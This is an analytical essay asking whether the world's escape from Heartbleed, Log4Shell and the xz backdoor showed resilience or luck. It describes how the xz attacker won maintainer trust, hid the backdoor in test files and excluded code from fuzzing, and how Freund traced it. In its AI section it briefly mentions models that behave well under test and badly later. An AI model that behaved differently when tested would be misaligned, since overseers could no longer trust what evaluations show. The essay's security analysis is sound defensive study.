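# Whether surviving Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the xz backdoor shows resilience or luck

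## The three flaws and the question they raise

Heartbleed (made public in April 2014), Log4Shell (December 2021) and the xz backdoor (March 2024) are security flaws in open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, copy and reuse. Each was in a component that many other programs rely on, and each exposed, or would soon have exposed, a large share of the world's servers. Nobody has traced a catastrophe to any of them. Some specialists take this as evidence that open code and fast repairs are effective. Others think the world was lucky and that similar flaws remain undiscovered in widely used software.

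### Shared dependencies

Programmers rarely write a whole program themselves. When they need to encrypt traffic, compress a file or keep a log, they use an existing library, which often includes other libraries. Software that many programs include in this way is called a shared dependency. Sharing it saves a lot of work, but any flaw in it reaches every program that includes it, often without the knowledge of the people who run those programs.

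Nobody can say exactly how many programs that is. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first inquiry by a US government panel on major security incidents, reports almost 7,000 open-source projects that depended on Log4j, the library with the Log4Shell flaw, and 28.6 million downloads over three months. But commercial products include Log4j too, and no customer list exists. The Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that supports the project, declined to guess, writing in *Apache Log4j CVEs* that any total "would merely be speculation".

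OpenSSL, the encryption library with the Heartbleed flaw, is easier to measure because researchers can probe web servers from outside. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable, and found that at least 44 of the top 100 sites had been. The range is wide because many sites fixed the flaw before anyone could scan them, so the team had to infer their earlier state from their server software and the protocol versions they supported.

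The xz case shows how a program can come to depend on code it does not use directly. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two widely used versions of Linux, used XZ Utils, a set of compression tools. OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines, does not itself use xz. But Debian and several other Linux distributions modify OpenSSH so that it can report to systemd, the program that starts and supervises a machine's services, and the library for that reporting loaded the xz library. As a result, xz code ran inside OpenSSH on some distributions and not on others, though neither project's developers had added the connection.

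### Accidents and implants

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and it usually gets into the code by accident. An implant is a flaw or hidden function that someone added on purpose. A backdoor is an implant that gives secret access or triggers secret behaviour. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) gives the example of vsFTPd, a file-transfer server. Attackers broke into the site that distributed it and for several days offered a version that gave full control of the machine to anyone who entered a certain username.

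The difference is intent, which code does not reveal directly. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a security report from the code-hosting company GitHub, uses the word "bugdoor" for a backdoor that looks like a convenient mistake. According to the report, a good one can be indistinguishable from a real mistake, so investigators have to look for other signs, such as a hijacked account. GitHub's analysts examined a random sample of 521 security advisories and tied 17% of them to plainly malicious behaviour. There is therefore some doubt about any flaw that looks like an accident, including Heartbleed and Log4Shell.

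### Heartbleed

OpenSSL encrypts communication between computers. The version released in March 2012 added a function called the heartbeat, which lets either side check that the other is still connected. One side sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the same message back. OpenSSL failed to check the stated length against the message it received. OpenSSL (2014) reported in its advisory that if the stated length was too great, the reply filled the difference with adjacent data from the machine's memory, up to 64 kilobytes at a time. That memory could hold passwords, private messages or the secret keys a server uses to prove its identity.

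The fix added one check that discards any heartbeat message whose stated length exceeds its actual length. Ordinary web traffic hardly needed the heartbeat, but operators could not turn it off in the settings and had to rebuild the library without it.

The available evidence suggests that Heartbleed was a mistake. The Los Angeles Times (2014) reported that Robin Seggelmann, the German programmer who wrote the code, said both he and the reviewer had overlooked the missing check. He had written the code for a research project at the University of Münster. Deutsche Telekom, his later employer, published his account of the work and complained of "absurd conspiracy theories" about him. His account alone is weak evidence, since a saboteur would offer the same explanation. But he contributed under his own name, he had submitted many other fixes, and forgetting to check a length is a common mistake.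 Nobody has produced evidence that he did it deliberately.

### Log4Shell

Log4j records events in programs written in Java. Its "lookups" feature replaces a placeholder in the text with a value from somewhere else. In July 2013 a volunteer proposed a patch that let lookups fetch that value from another computer on the network. The Log4j team reviewed the patch and accepted it.

Programs routinely log text that strangers send them, such as a name typed into a form, a search query, or a browser's name and version. An attacker could include a placeholder that made Log4j fetch code from a machine the attacker chose and run it. Log4Shell could therefore let an attacker take over a server, whereas Heartbleed let an attacker read the server's memory. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology gave Log4Shell a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible.

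The Apache Software Foundation announced the addition openly, listing it among the release's new features and thanking the contributor by name. Log4j worked as designed, but the design was dangerous, so a reviewer who compared the code with its stated purpose would have found no mismatch. Heartbleed was a different sort of accident, because the code did not do what the programmer intended.

The danger had been public for years. At the Black Hat security conference in 2016, two researchers showed how attackers could run code through this type of lookup, and the Cyber Safety Review Board lists related warnings from 2015, 2017 and 2019. Apache did not receive the report that led to a fix until November 2021.

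### The xz backdoor

Lasse Collin had worked on XZ Utils and its forerunner since 2005 and by 2021 maintained it largely alone, as what he called "an unpaid hobby project". *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what happened next from mailing lists and code records. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent in a first, harmless patch, then more patches, most of them useful. In 2022 several other accounts, which have left no trace elsewhere on the internet, began to complain about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control, which he did. By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a release for the first time.

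Some of the work that followed looks like preparation. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) points to a change in mid-2023 that introduced the mechanism the backdoor later used to attach itself. Jia Tan then asked Google's automated testing service to leave that mechanism out of its tests of xz. The service's software identified the request as coming from an official maintainer and marked it as ready to accept.

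On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added files to the project's test data. Such data normally includes deliberately damaged files that no human can read, and two of the new files contained the disguised backdoor. The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0. Its download package included a script that was missing from the public code repository, so someone who read only the repository would not have seen it. When a distribution built the package, the script extracted the backdoor from the test files and put it into the library.

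The finished backdoor let anyone who held a particular secret key run commands on a server without logging in. Andres Freund, an engineer, exposed it after noticing that logins had become slow. In his public report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he wrote that someone might have broken into the computer of the maintainer, Jia Tan. He thought this less likely because Jia Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. Whether or not Jia Tan was responsible, somebody built the backdoor deliberately and worked hard to hide it, which makes it the only implant among the three flaws.

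### How long each flaw stayed hidden

A flaw's hidden lifetime is the time between its release and its discovery by someone who reports it. The Heartbleed dates below come from Durumeric and colleagues. The Log4Shell dates come from the Review Board, except the release date, which is in the Apache Software Foundation's release history. The xz dates come from the *Timeline*, and the date of the clean release comes from Collin, who posts as Larhzu.

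| | Heartbleed | Log4Shell | xz backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of flaw | Vulnerability | Vulnerability | Implant |
| First release with the flaw | 14 March 2012 | 14 September 2013 | 24 February 2024 |
| Private report to those who could repair it | 1 April 2014 | 24 November 2021 | 28 March 2024 |
| Publication | 7 April 2014 | 9 December 2021 | 29 March 2024 |
| Fix | 7 April 2014 | 10 December 2021 | 28 March 2024 (Debian returns to older code); 29 May 2024 (clean new release) |
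| Hidden lifetime | 2 years and 1 week | 8 years and 2 months | 33 days |

A few of these figures depend on the choice of start and end dates. The Heartbleed lifetime ends on 21 March 2014, by which time a Google employee had found the flaw. Google told the OpenSSL team eleven days later. The date of Log4Shell's discovery is not public, so its lifetime is counted to the date it was reported and may be slightly too long. That count also starts from a test version, but counting from the general release of Log4j 2.0 in 2014 still gives about seven years.

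Log4Shell stayed hidden about four times as long as Heartbleed, although Log4j's developers had announced the feature behind it and others had described the danger. Log4j spread into thousands of packages during those years, which put more systems at risk and meant more people could have examined the code, but this wide use did not lead to a quick discovery.

The implant had by far the shortest hidden lifetime, which is perhaps surprising given how hard its author worked to conceal it. A plausible mechanical reason is that the xz backdoor had to run extra code every time the SSH server started, which took time and produced errors, while a missing check does nothing until somebody exploits it. A bugdoor-style implant would give off no such signals. The 33-day figure also comes from a single implant that somebody caught. Implants that nobody has caught have no end date to record, so this figure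 cannot represent implants in general.

How long the xz attack went unnoticed also depends on where the count starts. The backdoor code was hidden for five weeks, but the operation went unrecognised for almost two years and five months, from Jia Tan's first patch to Freund's report. That is longer than Heartbleed lay undiscovered, and the attacker held a position of trust for more than a year of it.

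### Resilience and luck

Two families escape unhurt from house fires at night. A smoke alarm woke one family, while the other was alerted by a neighbour who happened to be up late, saw the flames and hammered on the door. Only the family with the alarm could expect to survive a second fire.

The same test can sort the outcomes of software flaws. An outcome shows resilience if it would have been about as good had the chance details gone differently, and luck if it depended on chance details that could easily have gone the other way. This can be expressed as a probability, *p*, which is the share of cases that would end in serious harm if everything durable about the situation stayed fixed and the accidental details varied. The durable features include the number of people who test new releases, the way distributions stage their updates and how quickly operators install repairs. The accidental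 details include who was working on what that month and which bug in the attacker's code showed itself first. Resilience means that *p* was low, while luck means that *p* was substantial but serious harm didn't happen. Since *p* can take any value between 0 and 1, the answer for a given flaw may well be "somewhat lucky".

It is hard to decide which circumstances to treat as chance when judging how the xz backdoor was found. One particular engineer happened to look into slow logins, but many engineers run unfinished versions of Linux and investigate when something seems off, and that is a durable feature of how the software gets made. People who disagree about xz often agree on every fact and differ over whether to describe the discovery as one engineer's chance find or as a result of this common practice.

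In Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that the world "got really lucky" and that he believed similar operations had succeeded before. Red Hat, whose engineers took part in the response, concluded that the event had "actually displayed" the strength of the open-source community. Kokkonis and his co-authors write that known attempts to plant backdoors in widely used projects "were stopped only by luck and manual review", which credits both chance and a lasting practice but leaves open how much each contributed. Seggelmann expressed both views about his own mistake, which caused Heartbleed. The Register's *OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014) reports him saying that too few people were scrutinising OpenSSL, and TechSpot reports him saying that the discovery showed the power of open source.

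### Finding the flaw and limiting the harm

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. The first is how early someone finds the flaw and whether they report it or use it. The second is how much harm attackers do, both while the flaw is secret and between its publication and the repair of the last exposed machine. There can be luck in one and resilience in the other. For example, a flaw might be found purely by accident but do little damage because operators repaired their systems within hours. Or a dependable search might find a flaw only after a spy agency had used it for years to read people's mail.

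Accidental vulnerabilities and deliberate backdoors are also dangerous at different times. Nobody may know about an accidental vulnerability while it is hidden, so it can exist for eight years without doing harm, unless an attacker finds it independently and keeps quiet. The main danger comes at publication, when every attacker can learn of it at once. Heartbleed had a fix ready on the day it was published, but Log4Shell became public a day before the official release that fixed it.

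At least one hostile party knows about an implant from the first day, so defenders are at risk for its entire hidden lifetime. Publication matters much less, at least for a backdoor like the one in xz, which nobody could use without its owner's key. The 33 days in the table and the 8 years therefore do not measure the same danger, and a short hidden lifetime helped defenders much more with xz than it would have with either of the other two flaws.

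## The case for resilience

On the optimistic reading, *p* was low for all three flaws. If the people who found them had been busy with something else, someone else would have found the flaws soon afterwards and the damage would still have been small. The plainest statements of this view came after xz, which looks like the hardest of the three cases to reconcile with it. Two weeks after the discovery, a co-founder of Tidelift, a company that pays open-source maintainers, wrote in *Is xz actually an open source success story* that "xz shows the open source model working". ZDNET's *This backdoor almost infected Linux everywhere* quotes Mark Atwood, an engineer in Amazon's open-source office, as saying, "The attack failed because it was open source." Aeva Black, who led open-source security at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, agreed in DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor* (2024),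 a set of interviews with five specialists. Black agreed because the agency had seen no compromises resulting from xz.

Put together, the argument has five steps:

1. Open code lets outsiders look, so many more people can find a flaw than any one company employs.
2. An outsider did find each of these flaws, and reported it instead of using it.
3. Fixes came within days.
4. Defences outside the flawed component limited what attackers could do.
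5. Each scare left stronger institutions behind, so the next flaw should do less harm.

The claim about outsiders holds in all three cases. A Google employee found Heartbleed, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba found Log4Shell, and Freund, who works for Microsoft, found the xz backdoor. None of them maintained the software. The claim that fixes come quickly holds for Heartbleed and xz, but Apache took sixteen days to fix Log4j.

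A flaw in a library is rarely all an attacker needs, because defences outside the library can still block the attack. A firewall that blocks outgoing connections can stop a server from fetching an attacker's code through Log4j, and the xz backdoor was no use against a machine that accepted no logins from the internet. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that attackers exploited Log4Shell less than many experts had predicted.

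### Many eyes

The theory behind the first step predates all three flaws. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999), the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and called this Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. His longer version was that, with enough testers and developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone".

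Many people looking at the same software could catch a flaw even if none of them is especially good at finding bugs. Suppose *n* people look at it, each with the same small chance *q* of noticing a particular flaw. If they look independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is one in a thousand, a thousand people have a 63% chance of finding the flaw between them, and five thousand have a chance above 99%. O'Reilly's *Attacking Supply Chains at the Source* makes the same point about xz: "You really only need one set of eyeballs".

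But *n* includes only the people who actually look at the code. After Heartbleed, Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux and many other projects, said in Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* that Linus's law had failed because "the eyeballs weren't really looking". The programmer Jeff Atwood called Heartbleed a turning point for the law in Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*. He still thought the law was true as far as it went, since public code is likely to get more review than code that only ten employees can see. O'Reilly's estimate of how many people watch a typical project is "not enough—possibly none".

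Raymond's law covers testing as well as reading code. His longer version counts testers, and a passage from his essay quoted by Microsoft says Torvalds tried to maximise the hours people spent debugging, even if the software became less stable. Freund was acting as a tester when he noticed a slow login on an unfinished version of Debian. He could have noticed it with closed software too, but open source mattered when he traced the delay from the login program into a compression library that belonged to a different project. Tobie Langel, one of DFRLab's interviewees, argued that the investigation would have stopped there if the library had been proprietary.

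Supporters often compare xz with what would have happened in closed software. Mark Atwood imagined an attacker who spends two years getting an agent hired by a software contractor and then slips in the code, after which "nobody finds out". This is plausible but hard to test, because an undiscovered implant leaves no record. One known case suggests that malicious code in closed software can still be found, but more slowly. In early 2020, Russian intelligence officers put malware into updates of a closed-source network management product from SolarWinds. A customer, the security firm FireEye, exposed it that December, about nine months later, after the attackers had used it to enter government departments. The xz backdoor was found in 33 days and has no known victims. This gives the optimists only modest support, because it compares just two cases and the xz backdoor happened to be slow and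 noisy.

### Staged release

A stronger argument about xz concerns how far the backdoor had spread when Freund found it. Most Linux distributions release software in stages. In Debian, a new version of a package first enters the unstable branch. If nothing serious goes wrong, it moves to testing, and every couple of years testing becomes the stable release that cautious operators put on their servers. Fedora has a similar path from its development branch, Rawhide, through a beta. People who run the early branches expect breakage and report it.

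The xz backdoor reached these early branches and rolling distributions such as openSUSE Tumbleweed, which have no stable stage, but it did not reach the main stable releases. On this view, the early branches worked as intended.

Vu, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions*, interviewed seven maintainers from five distributions, and several of them made this case. They saw the distributions' slowness as a strength compared with registries such as PyPI, where programmers publish Python packages directly, because each stage allows time for scrutiny. This delay probably provides much of the protection, since only one of the five distributions, Wolfi, actively scanned its packages for malware. The maintainers still expected more attacks like xz, and doubted that their communities could reliably stop someone who patiently won a project's trust.

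On the day of the disclosure, a comment by zwenna (2024) on the Linux news site LWN, *A backdoor in xz*, started an argument about how much time had been left to catch the backdoor. Another reader pointed out that a few more weeks would have put it into Fedora 40 and Ubuntu 24.04. Ubuntu's long-term releases run on many servers, so this would have been a serious failure of the filter. Other distributions had much longer. Debian's next stable release did not come out until August 2025, and Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told DFRLab that the versions sold to large companies would have picked up the package later than the community ones. Each stage in between would have added victims, but also more people who might have noticed the slow logins the backdoor caused.

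Many of the people who run the early branches are developers, whose machines hold the keys to other systems. zwenna assumed that most Debian developers' computers were already compromised. Mitterer (2024), in *Re*, a reply to Freund's report, agreed that most servers were probably safe but worried that attackers could reach them through developers' machines or through the systems that build and distribute packages. Someone on LWN answered that few developers leave SSH open to the internet, which the backdoor needed. Fedora Magazine's *CVE-2024-3094* reported no evidence that the attackers ever used the backdoor. So staged release seems to have worked, but it protects ordinary users by exposing a group whose computers are unusually valuable to an attacker.

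### Recovering from surprises

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), offered a general defence of relying on recovery. He wrote about chemicals, nuclear power and the law of injury, not about software, but his distinction between anticipation and resilience suits it well. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them. Resilience, for him, means the capacity to cope with a danger once it has appeared and to learn from it. (In this sense it belongs to a society, not to a single outcome, but a resilient society should have fewer outcomes that depend on luck.)

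Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, explain why anticipation so often fails. To prevent a harm, people have to know what kind of harm to expect, how likely it is and what would stop it without making things worse. Resilience needs less foresight but a large stock of general resources, such as knowledge, wealth, organisation and good communication, that people can turn to any problem. Heartbleed was caused by a missing length check, Log4Shell by a dangerous logging feature and the xz compromise by a backdoor hidden in test files. These flaws had almost nothing in common, and a programme designed to prevent one would probably have missed the other two. Yet people dealt with all three using much the same general resources: engineers able to read unfamiliar code, private channels to maintainers, and update systems that could deliver a fix worldwide.

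Wildavsky also held that a whole system stays safe only if some of its parts take risks, which he called the rule of sacrifice. Staged release closely fits this rule, because users of unstable versions put up with failures so that users of stable versions encounter fewer.

*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of Wildavsky's book, reports that he accepted that anticipation is better when people can predict a danger and know what to do about it. Log4Shell arguably met both conditions, so by Wildavsky's test someone should have prevented it. Researchers had demonstrated attacks through this type of lookup five years earlier, and the remedy was to switch the feature off.

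Short also stresses that Wildavsky's case for backups holds only if they don't fail for the same reason as the part they replace. Shared dependencies break this condition, because the spare server usually runs the same library as the main one. Recovery also can't begin until someone notices a problem. A chemical spill or a crashed website is hard to miss, but a spy's backdoor may do harm without any visible damage to learn from. Resilience in Wildavsky's sense is therefore a better answer to accidental vulnerabilities than to implants.

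### What people built after each scare

If scares make the world safer, they should lead to visible improvements. Within weeks of Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, to which about a dozen technology companies each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years. Part of the money paid developers to work on OpenSSL full-time.

The most measurable result came from OSS-Fuzz, a free service Google launched in 2016. It tests open-source programs by fuzzing, which means feeding them huge numbers of malformed inputs and recording what breaks. By August 2023, Google counted more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that the service had helped projects find and fix. After Log4Shell, engineers extended it to catch similar flaws in Java programs. Jia Tan, the xz maintainer behind the backdoor, evidently saw OSS-Fuzz as a threat and asked for part of xz to be left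 out of its tests. That speaks well of the service, but it also shows that a maintainer could get around the tests with a simple request.

Other institutions are less closely tied to the three flaws. The Linux Foundation and its partners set up the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) in 2020, before Log4Shell, and it absorbed the earlier initiative. In February 2022, two months after Log4Shell, Microsoft and Google gave $5 million to start Alpha-Omega, a project that funds security work on important open-source software. Germany created what is now the Sovereign Tech Agency the same year to spend public money on maintaining shared code. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced another $12.5 million from seven companies and divisions, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, for OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega to manage.

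Some defenders also learned quickly from xz. Black told DFRLab that, within about a month, OpenSSF and the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, had noticed similar approaches to other maintainers and published a warning. Stewart Scott of the Atlantic Council, the think tank that runs DFRLab, suspected that analysts were now recognising an old trick rather than seeing new attackers copy Jia Tan. If he was right, detection had improved after xz, but earlier attempts had gone unnoticed.

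The common objection is that funding rises after a scare and then falls. Heartbleed drew attention to a vital library with too few maintainers. Seven years later Collin was maintaining xz almost alone, which Jia Tan exploited. Recent grants can also be short. The PHP Foundation, which supports a programming language behind much of the web, used Alpha-Omega money to create one full-time security post for six months, and part of the job is to plan for when the grant ends.

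Government support has been no steadier. In January 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. This fits Wildavsky's argument, quoted in Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire*, that safety "has a half-life" and declines unless people keep renewing it.

The objection applies more to people than to tools. OSS-Fuzz has run for years and tests far more software than anyone could review by hand, whereas paid maintainers depend on the next round of grants. But such tools mostly catch accidental flaws. Stopping another attacker like Jia Tan depends more on whether an overworked maintainer has trustworthy help, and it is much less certain that this has improved.

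### The same argument about AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a related case about AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They want policymakers to concentrate on resilience, which they define, following two legal scholars, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm", and to reject attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations. They argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is part of a fraud, so most of the protection has to come from filters and browsers. They also argue that AI often helps defenders more than attackers, since defenders can search their own systems and fix flaws before attackers find them. They cite Google's use of language models to improve its fuzzing of open-source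 software.

Their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), appeals to the history of computer security. Fuzzers and similar tools have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone, including criminals, could download these tools. The essay argues that defenders still ended up with the advantage, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. It does not mention Heartbleed, Log4Shell or xz. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was painful, with teenagers able to take major websites offline, and they call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming.

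This argument is mainly about people using AI to attack and defend other systems, not a claim that outsiders would find an implant in a widely shared model. They come closest to that claim when they discuss models that behave well under test and badly later. There they count the ability to examine a model's internals as an advantage for defenders, but say that its value depends on how the system is designed and on progress in interpretability, the study of how models work inside. That is a large condition, because Raymond's law assumes that people who look at something can understand it, and nobody can understand a published set of weights simply by reading its billions of numbers.

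They are closer to the pessimists on shared dependencies. They warn that if many applications rely on one model, attackers can exploit its vulnerabilities in all of them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They cite this as a reason to have more model makers.

### What the view predicts

The view that these cases show resilience can be tested. If people dependably discover flaws, different people should often find the same one independently, as Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon did with Heartbleed. Many flaws that only one person came close to noticing would be evidence against resilience.

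Harm should also stay low when a flaw becomes public before a fix is released. Log4Shell is the best test of this among the three, because attackers had a head start and could use the flaw to take over servers. A good outcome there supports the optimists' case more than a good outcome when everything went to plan.

Finally, flaws should stay hidden for less time as tools and funding improve. The average age of discovered flaws is a poor measure of this, because better searching also turns up old flaws and so may raise the average for a while. A fairer test groups flaws by the year they entered the code and measures the share of each group found within, say, two years. If the optimists are right, that share should be higher for recent code than for code from the time of Heartbleed. This test still requires an estimate of the flaws nobody has found yet, since they belong in each group's total.

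## The case for luck

On the pessimistic reading, *p* was substantial, and the world avoided serious harm only because several small things went right. The best evidence comes from xz, because the man who discovered the backdoor has explained in detail how he found it and how easily he could have missed it.

### How Freund found the backdoor

Andres Freund works on PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, and specialises in making it faster. In March 2024 he was testing whether a colleague's change to the way it reads from disk slowed down queries whose data was already in memory. This meant looking for a difference of 1 or 2%. He said on the podcast Oxide and Friends (2024) that his timings varied too much between runs, so he checked whether anything else was using the processor.

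His machine was connected directly to the internet, where automated programs constantly try to log in to any SSH server. Rejecting these attempts should have taken almost no work, yet the SSH processes were using a surprising amount of processor time. He saw this several times over a few hours before he investigated with a profiler, a tool that records which code the processor is spending its time on. A failed login should not involve compression, but the profiler traced the processor time to liblzma, the xz compression library, without being able to identify the function responsible.

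This seemed familiar, but he could not immediately remember why. About a month earlier, after he updated some packages, his automated PostgreSQL tests had begun to produce errors from Valgrind, a tool that detects improper use of memory. He had failed to find the cause, then had to travel and dropped the matter. The profiler now showed the same names he had seen in those errors. Luckily, his machine had kept a history of the commands he typed at the time.

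He told the podcast that he "stopped investigating and started investigating a couple times". Several of his tests gave misleading results. When he started the SSH server by hand, the delay disappeared, because the backdoor stayed inactive unless the server started in the usual way. When he built xz from the source code that GitHub offers for download, the result had no backdoor, because the malicious script was only in the release package. The backdoor also interfered with debuggers, so he used a feature of Intel processors that records every step a program takes.

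Freund was sure within hours that something was wrong, but he needed a few days to trace the problem to xz itself. For much of that time he thought someone had tampered with Debian's copy. He would normally have written next to the xz project's security contact, but that was Jia Tan, so he wrote to Debian and to a private list for Linux distributions instead. Others then helped him with the analysis.

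Most short accounts say that Freund noticed his logins had become slow. Just Security's *Software Backdoor is a Wakeup Call for Cybersecurity*, for example, describes him logging in to remote computers and finding that it took half a second longer than it should. Freund corrected this version in an LWN comment on the day of the disclosure, writing, "I didn't even notice it during logging in with ssh". The confusion may come from his own public report, where he showed the backdoor's effect by comparing the time for a failed login with the clean library (0.299 seconds) and the backdoored one (0.807 seconds).

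The correction strengthens the case for luck. Everyone who ran an affected system could have noticed the login delay for up to a month, but Freund is the only person known to have traced it to its source. He did so because he was watching the processor on a machine that should have been idle, and because his work that day required him to care about small disturbances. If a slow login had been enough to expose the backdoor, everyone else running an affected system would have had a fair chance of finding it too.

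### What could have gone differently

Several steps in this chain could have failed. The table separates what Freund's account and the project's records show from what he or others suppose.

| Link | Documented | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|
| The backdoor was slow | It added about half a second of processor time to a login attempt | Freund would probably have missed a faster version |
| It caused memory errors | Valgrind reported them on his machine weeks earlier | He might not have pursued the slow processes without them |
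| The test machine made it visible | It had slow processor cores, faced the internet and refused password logins | On another machine he might have seen a smaller effect, or blamed it on normal password checks |
| He was doing the right work | He was measuring tiny differences in speed | In another year he might have spent those weeks reviewing code |
| He had the skill and persistence | He knew how to trace a program's start-up, and kept returning to the problem | Few others would have got as far |
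| A systemd change was coming | A developer proposed it on 29 February and the project adopted it on 5 March | It hurried the attacker into releasing faulty code |

The slowness matters most, because without it Freund would have had no reason to look at SSH. It was largely the attacker's mistake. The backdoor had to find certain functions in the libraries that the SSH server loads, and it stored their names in scrambled form to hide them. Comparing the scrambled names with the real ones took many steps per character, and the backdoor looked up far more names than it needed at that stage. This wasted work is visible in the code, and Freund thinks a leaner design would have added perhaps tens of milliseconds. He suspects that less experienced people were reusing techniques that more skilled colleagues had developed.

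A lasting defence also contributed to the slowness. When a program starts, it fills in a table with the addresses of the functions it borrows from libraries. Many distributions now lock this table as soon as it is complete, so the xz backdoor needed much more complicated code to change an address before the lock. Freund told the podcast that he used to doubt whether partial barriers like this one justified the processor time they used. After xz he valued them more, because they force an attacker to do things that somebody may notice. Optimists can fairly count this defence as resilience.

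Bryan Cantrill, one of the podcast's hosts, suggested that open source deserved some of the credit too. His theory was that the attacker had to hide the backdoor elaborately because the code was public, and that the hiding may have made it slow. Freund disagreed, because the methods that kept the malicious script out of the public repository had no effect on the speed of the finished program. He also thought nobody would have noticed if the attacker had put the script in the repository.

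The systemd link is the weakest of the six. The proposed change would have made systemd's library load xz only when needed, closing the backdoor's route into SSH. Freund thinks the attacker expected this and rushed. He points out that Jia Tan added the new test files only a day before the release and that no test used them. But according to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, the first backdoored version came out five days before anyone proposed the change. Developers had mentioned the idea twice in late January, so the attacker could have known about it, though nobody has shown that they did. The change better explains what happened in March, when Jia Tan was repairing the first version and pressing distributions to adopt the new one.

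### If he had missed it

Fedora 40 came out on 23 April 2024 and Ubuntu 24.04 on 25 April, both less than four weeks after Freund's public report. The backdoor was already in the Fedora beta, and Jia Tan had been emailing a Fedora developer about the new version since February. Ubuntu is a less certain case, because Jia Tan asked for the second backdoored version to go into Ubuntu on 28 March, the day Freund privately reported the backdoor, and the Ubuntu developers might have refused so close to a release.

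Schneier on Security says Debian and Red Hat Linux were only weeks away from including the backdoor too. That is too pessimistic for Debian's next stable version, which was not due until 2025. By then Debian would also have adopted the systemd change that blocked the backdoor's route into SSH. An attacker who still controlled xz might have found another route, but only with more work and risk. So the immediate danger was to Fedora and probably Ubuntu.

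The backdoor's owner could run any command on an affected server, so they could have stolen encryption keys or installed other malware. Schneier thought the result would have been "much, much worse" than the SolarWinds attack. The backdoor worked only on servers that were reachable over the network, linked SSH to systemd, and used one common family of processors. The access it gave is well documented, but nobody knows how the attacker meant to use it, so any estimate of the harm is conjecture.

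More time would also have brought Jia Tan more trust. On 20 March, Lasse Collin, the original maintainer of xz, proposed listing Jia Tan beside him as a maintainer of the xz code in the Linux kernel, the core of every Linux system. There is no sign that Collin knew anything was wrong. If the proposal had gone through, Jia Tan would have had an official role in a far more important project.

### Whether someone else would have found it

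*Why Near-Miss Cyberattack Put US Officials and Tech Industry on Edge*, a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, quotes Freund as writing of his discovery, "We got unreasonably lucky here", and adding that nobody could count on it happening again. Satnam Narang, a researcher at the security company Tenable, told Reuters that "we really dodged a bullet". Just Security argues that "relying on luck is not a sustainable cybersecurity strategy". It says that no team set up to check software found the backdoor, and that requiring companies to list the components in their products probably would not have exposed it.

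Even if all the coincidences are accepted, a good reply is that almost any discovery looks improbable when described in enough detail. Freund needed a noisy benchmark, a month-old error and a free day to find the backdoor when he did, but someone else could have found it in a different way. Thousands of people were running the early versions, and the April releases would have exposed many more to the same symptoms. Cantrill made a version of this argument to Freund, saying he saw less luck in the story than determination to understand odd behaviour. Freund answered that luck had certainly played a part. He wavered on how long the backdoor would otherwise have lasted, but doubted it would have been years.

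This reply is right only if the symptoms would have lasted until someone else investigated them, and the history of the memory errors suggests they might not have. Valgrind errors began to appear on Red Hat's distributions on 4 March, and by 9 March Jia Tan had released a version designed to avoid them. Debian adopted that version on 27 March, and Freund was not sure he would have found the backdoor if Debian had adopted it sooner. Jia Tan could also have fixed the slowness, and Freund thought a version that took only a few milliseconds might have stayed hidden for a long time.

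The next person would also have had to suspect more than an ordinary bug. Other people did see the Valgrind errors, because a recent change in how Fedora compiled programs happened to make them appear there. Nobody recognised them as signs of an attack, and Jia Tan's false explanation was convincing enough to divert attention. Freund had silenced the same warning when he first saw it. Someone who followed normal practice and reported the problem privately to the project would have been writing to Jia Tan, who could have offered another explanation and another fix.

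Finally, the discovery had to come before the attacker did much damage. Freund thought the most realistic alternative was that someone would have found the backdoor only after a break-in, by analysing the attack and tracing it to xz.

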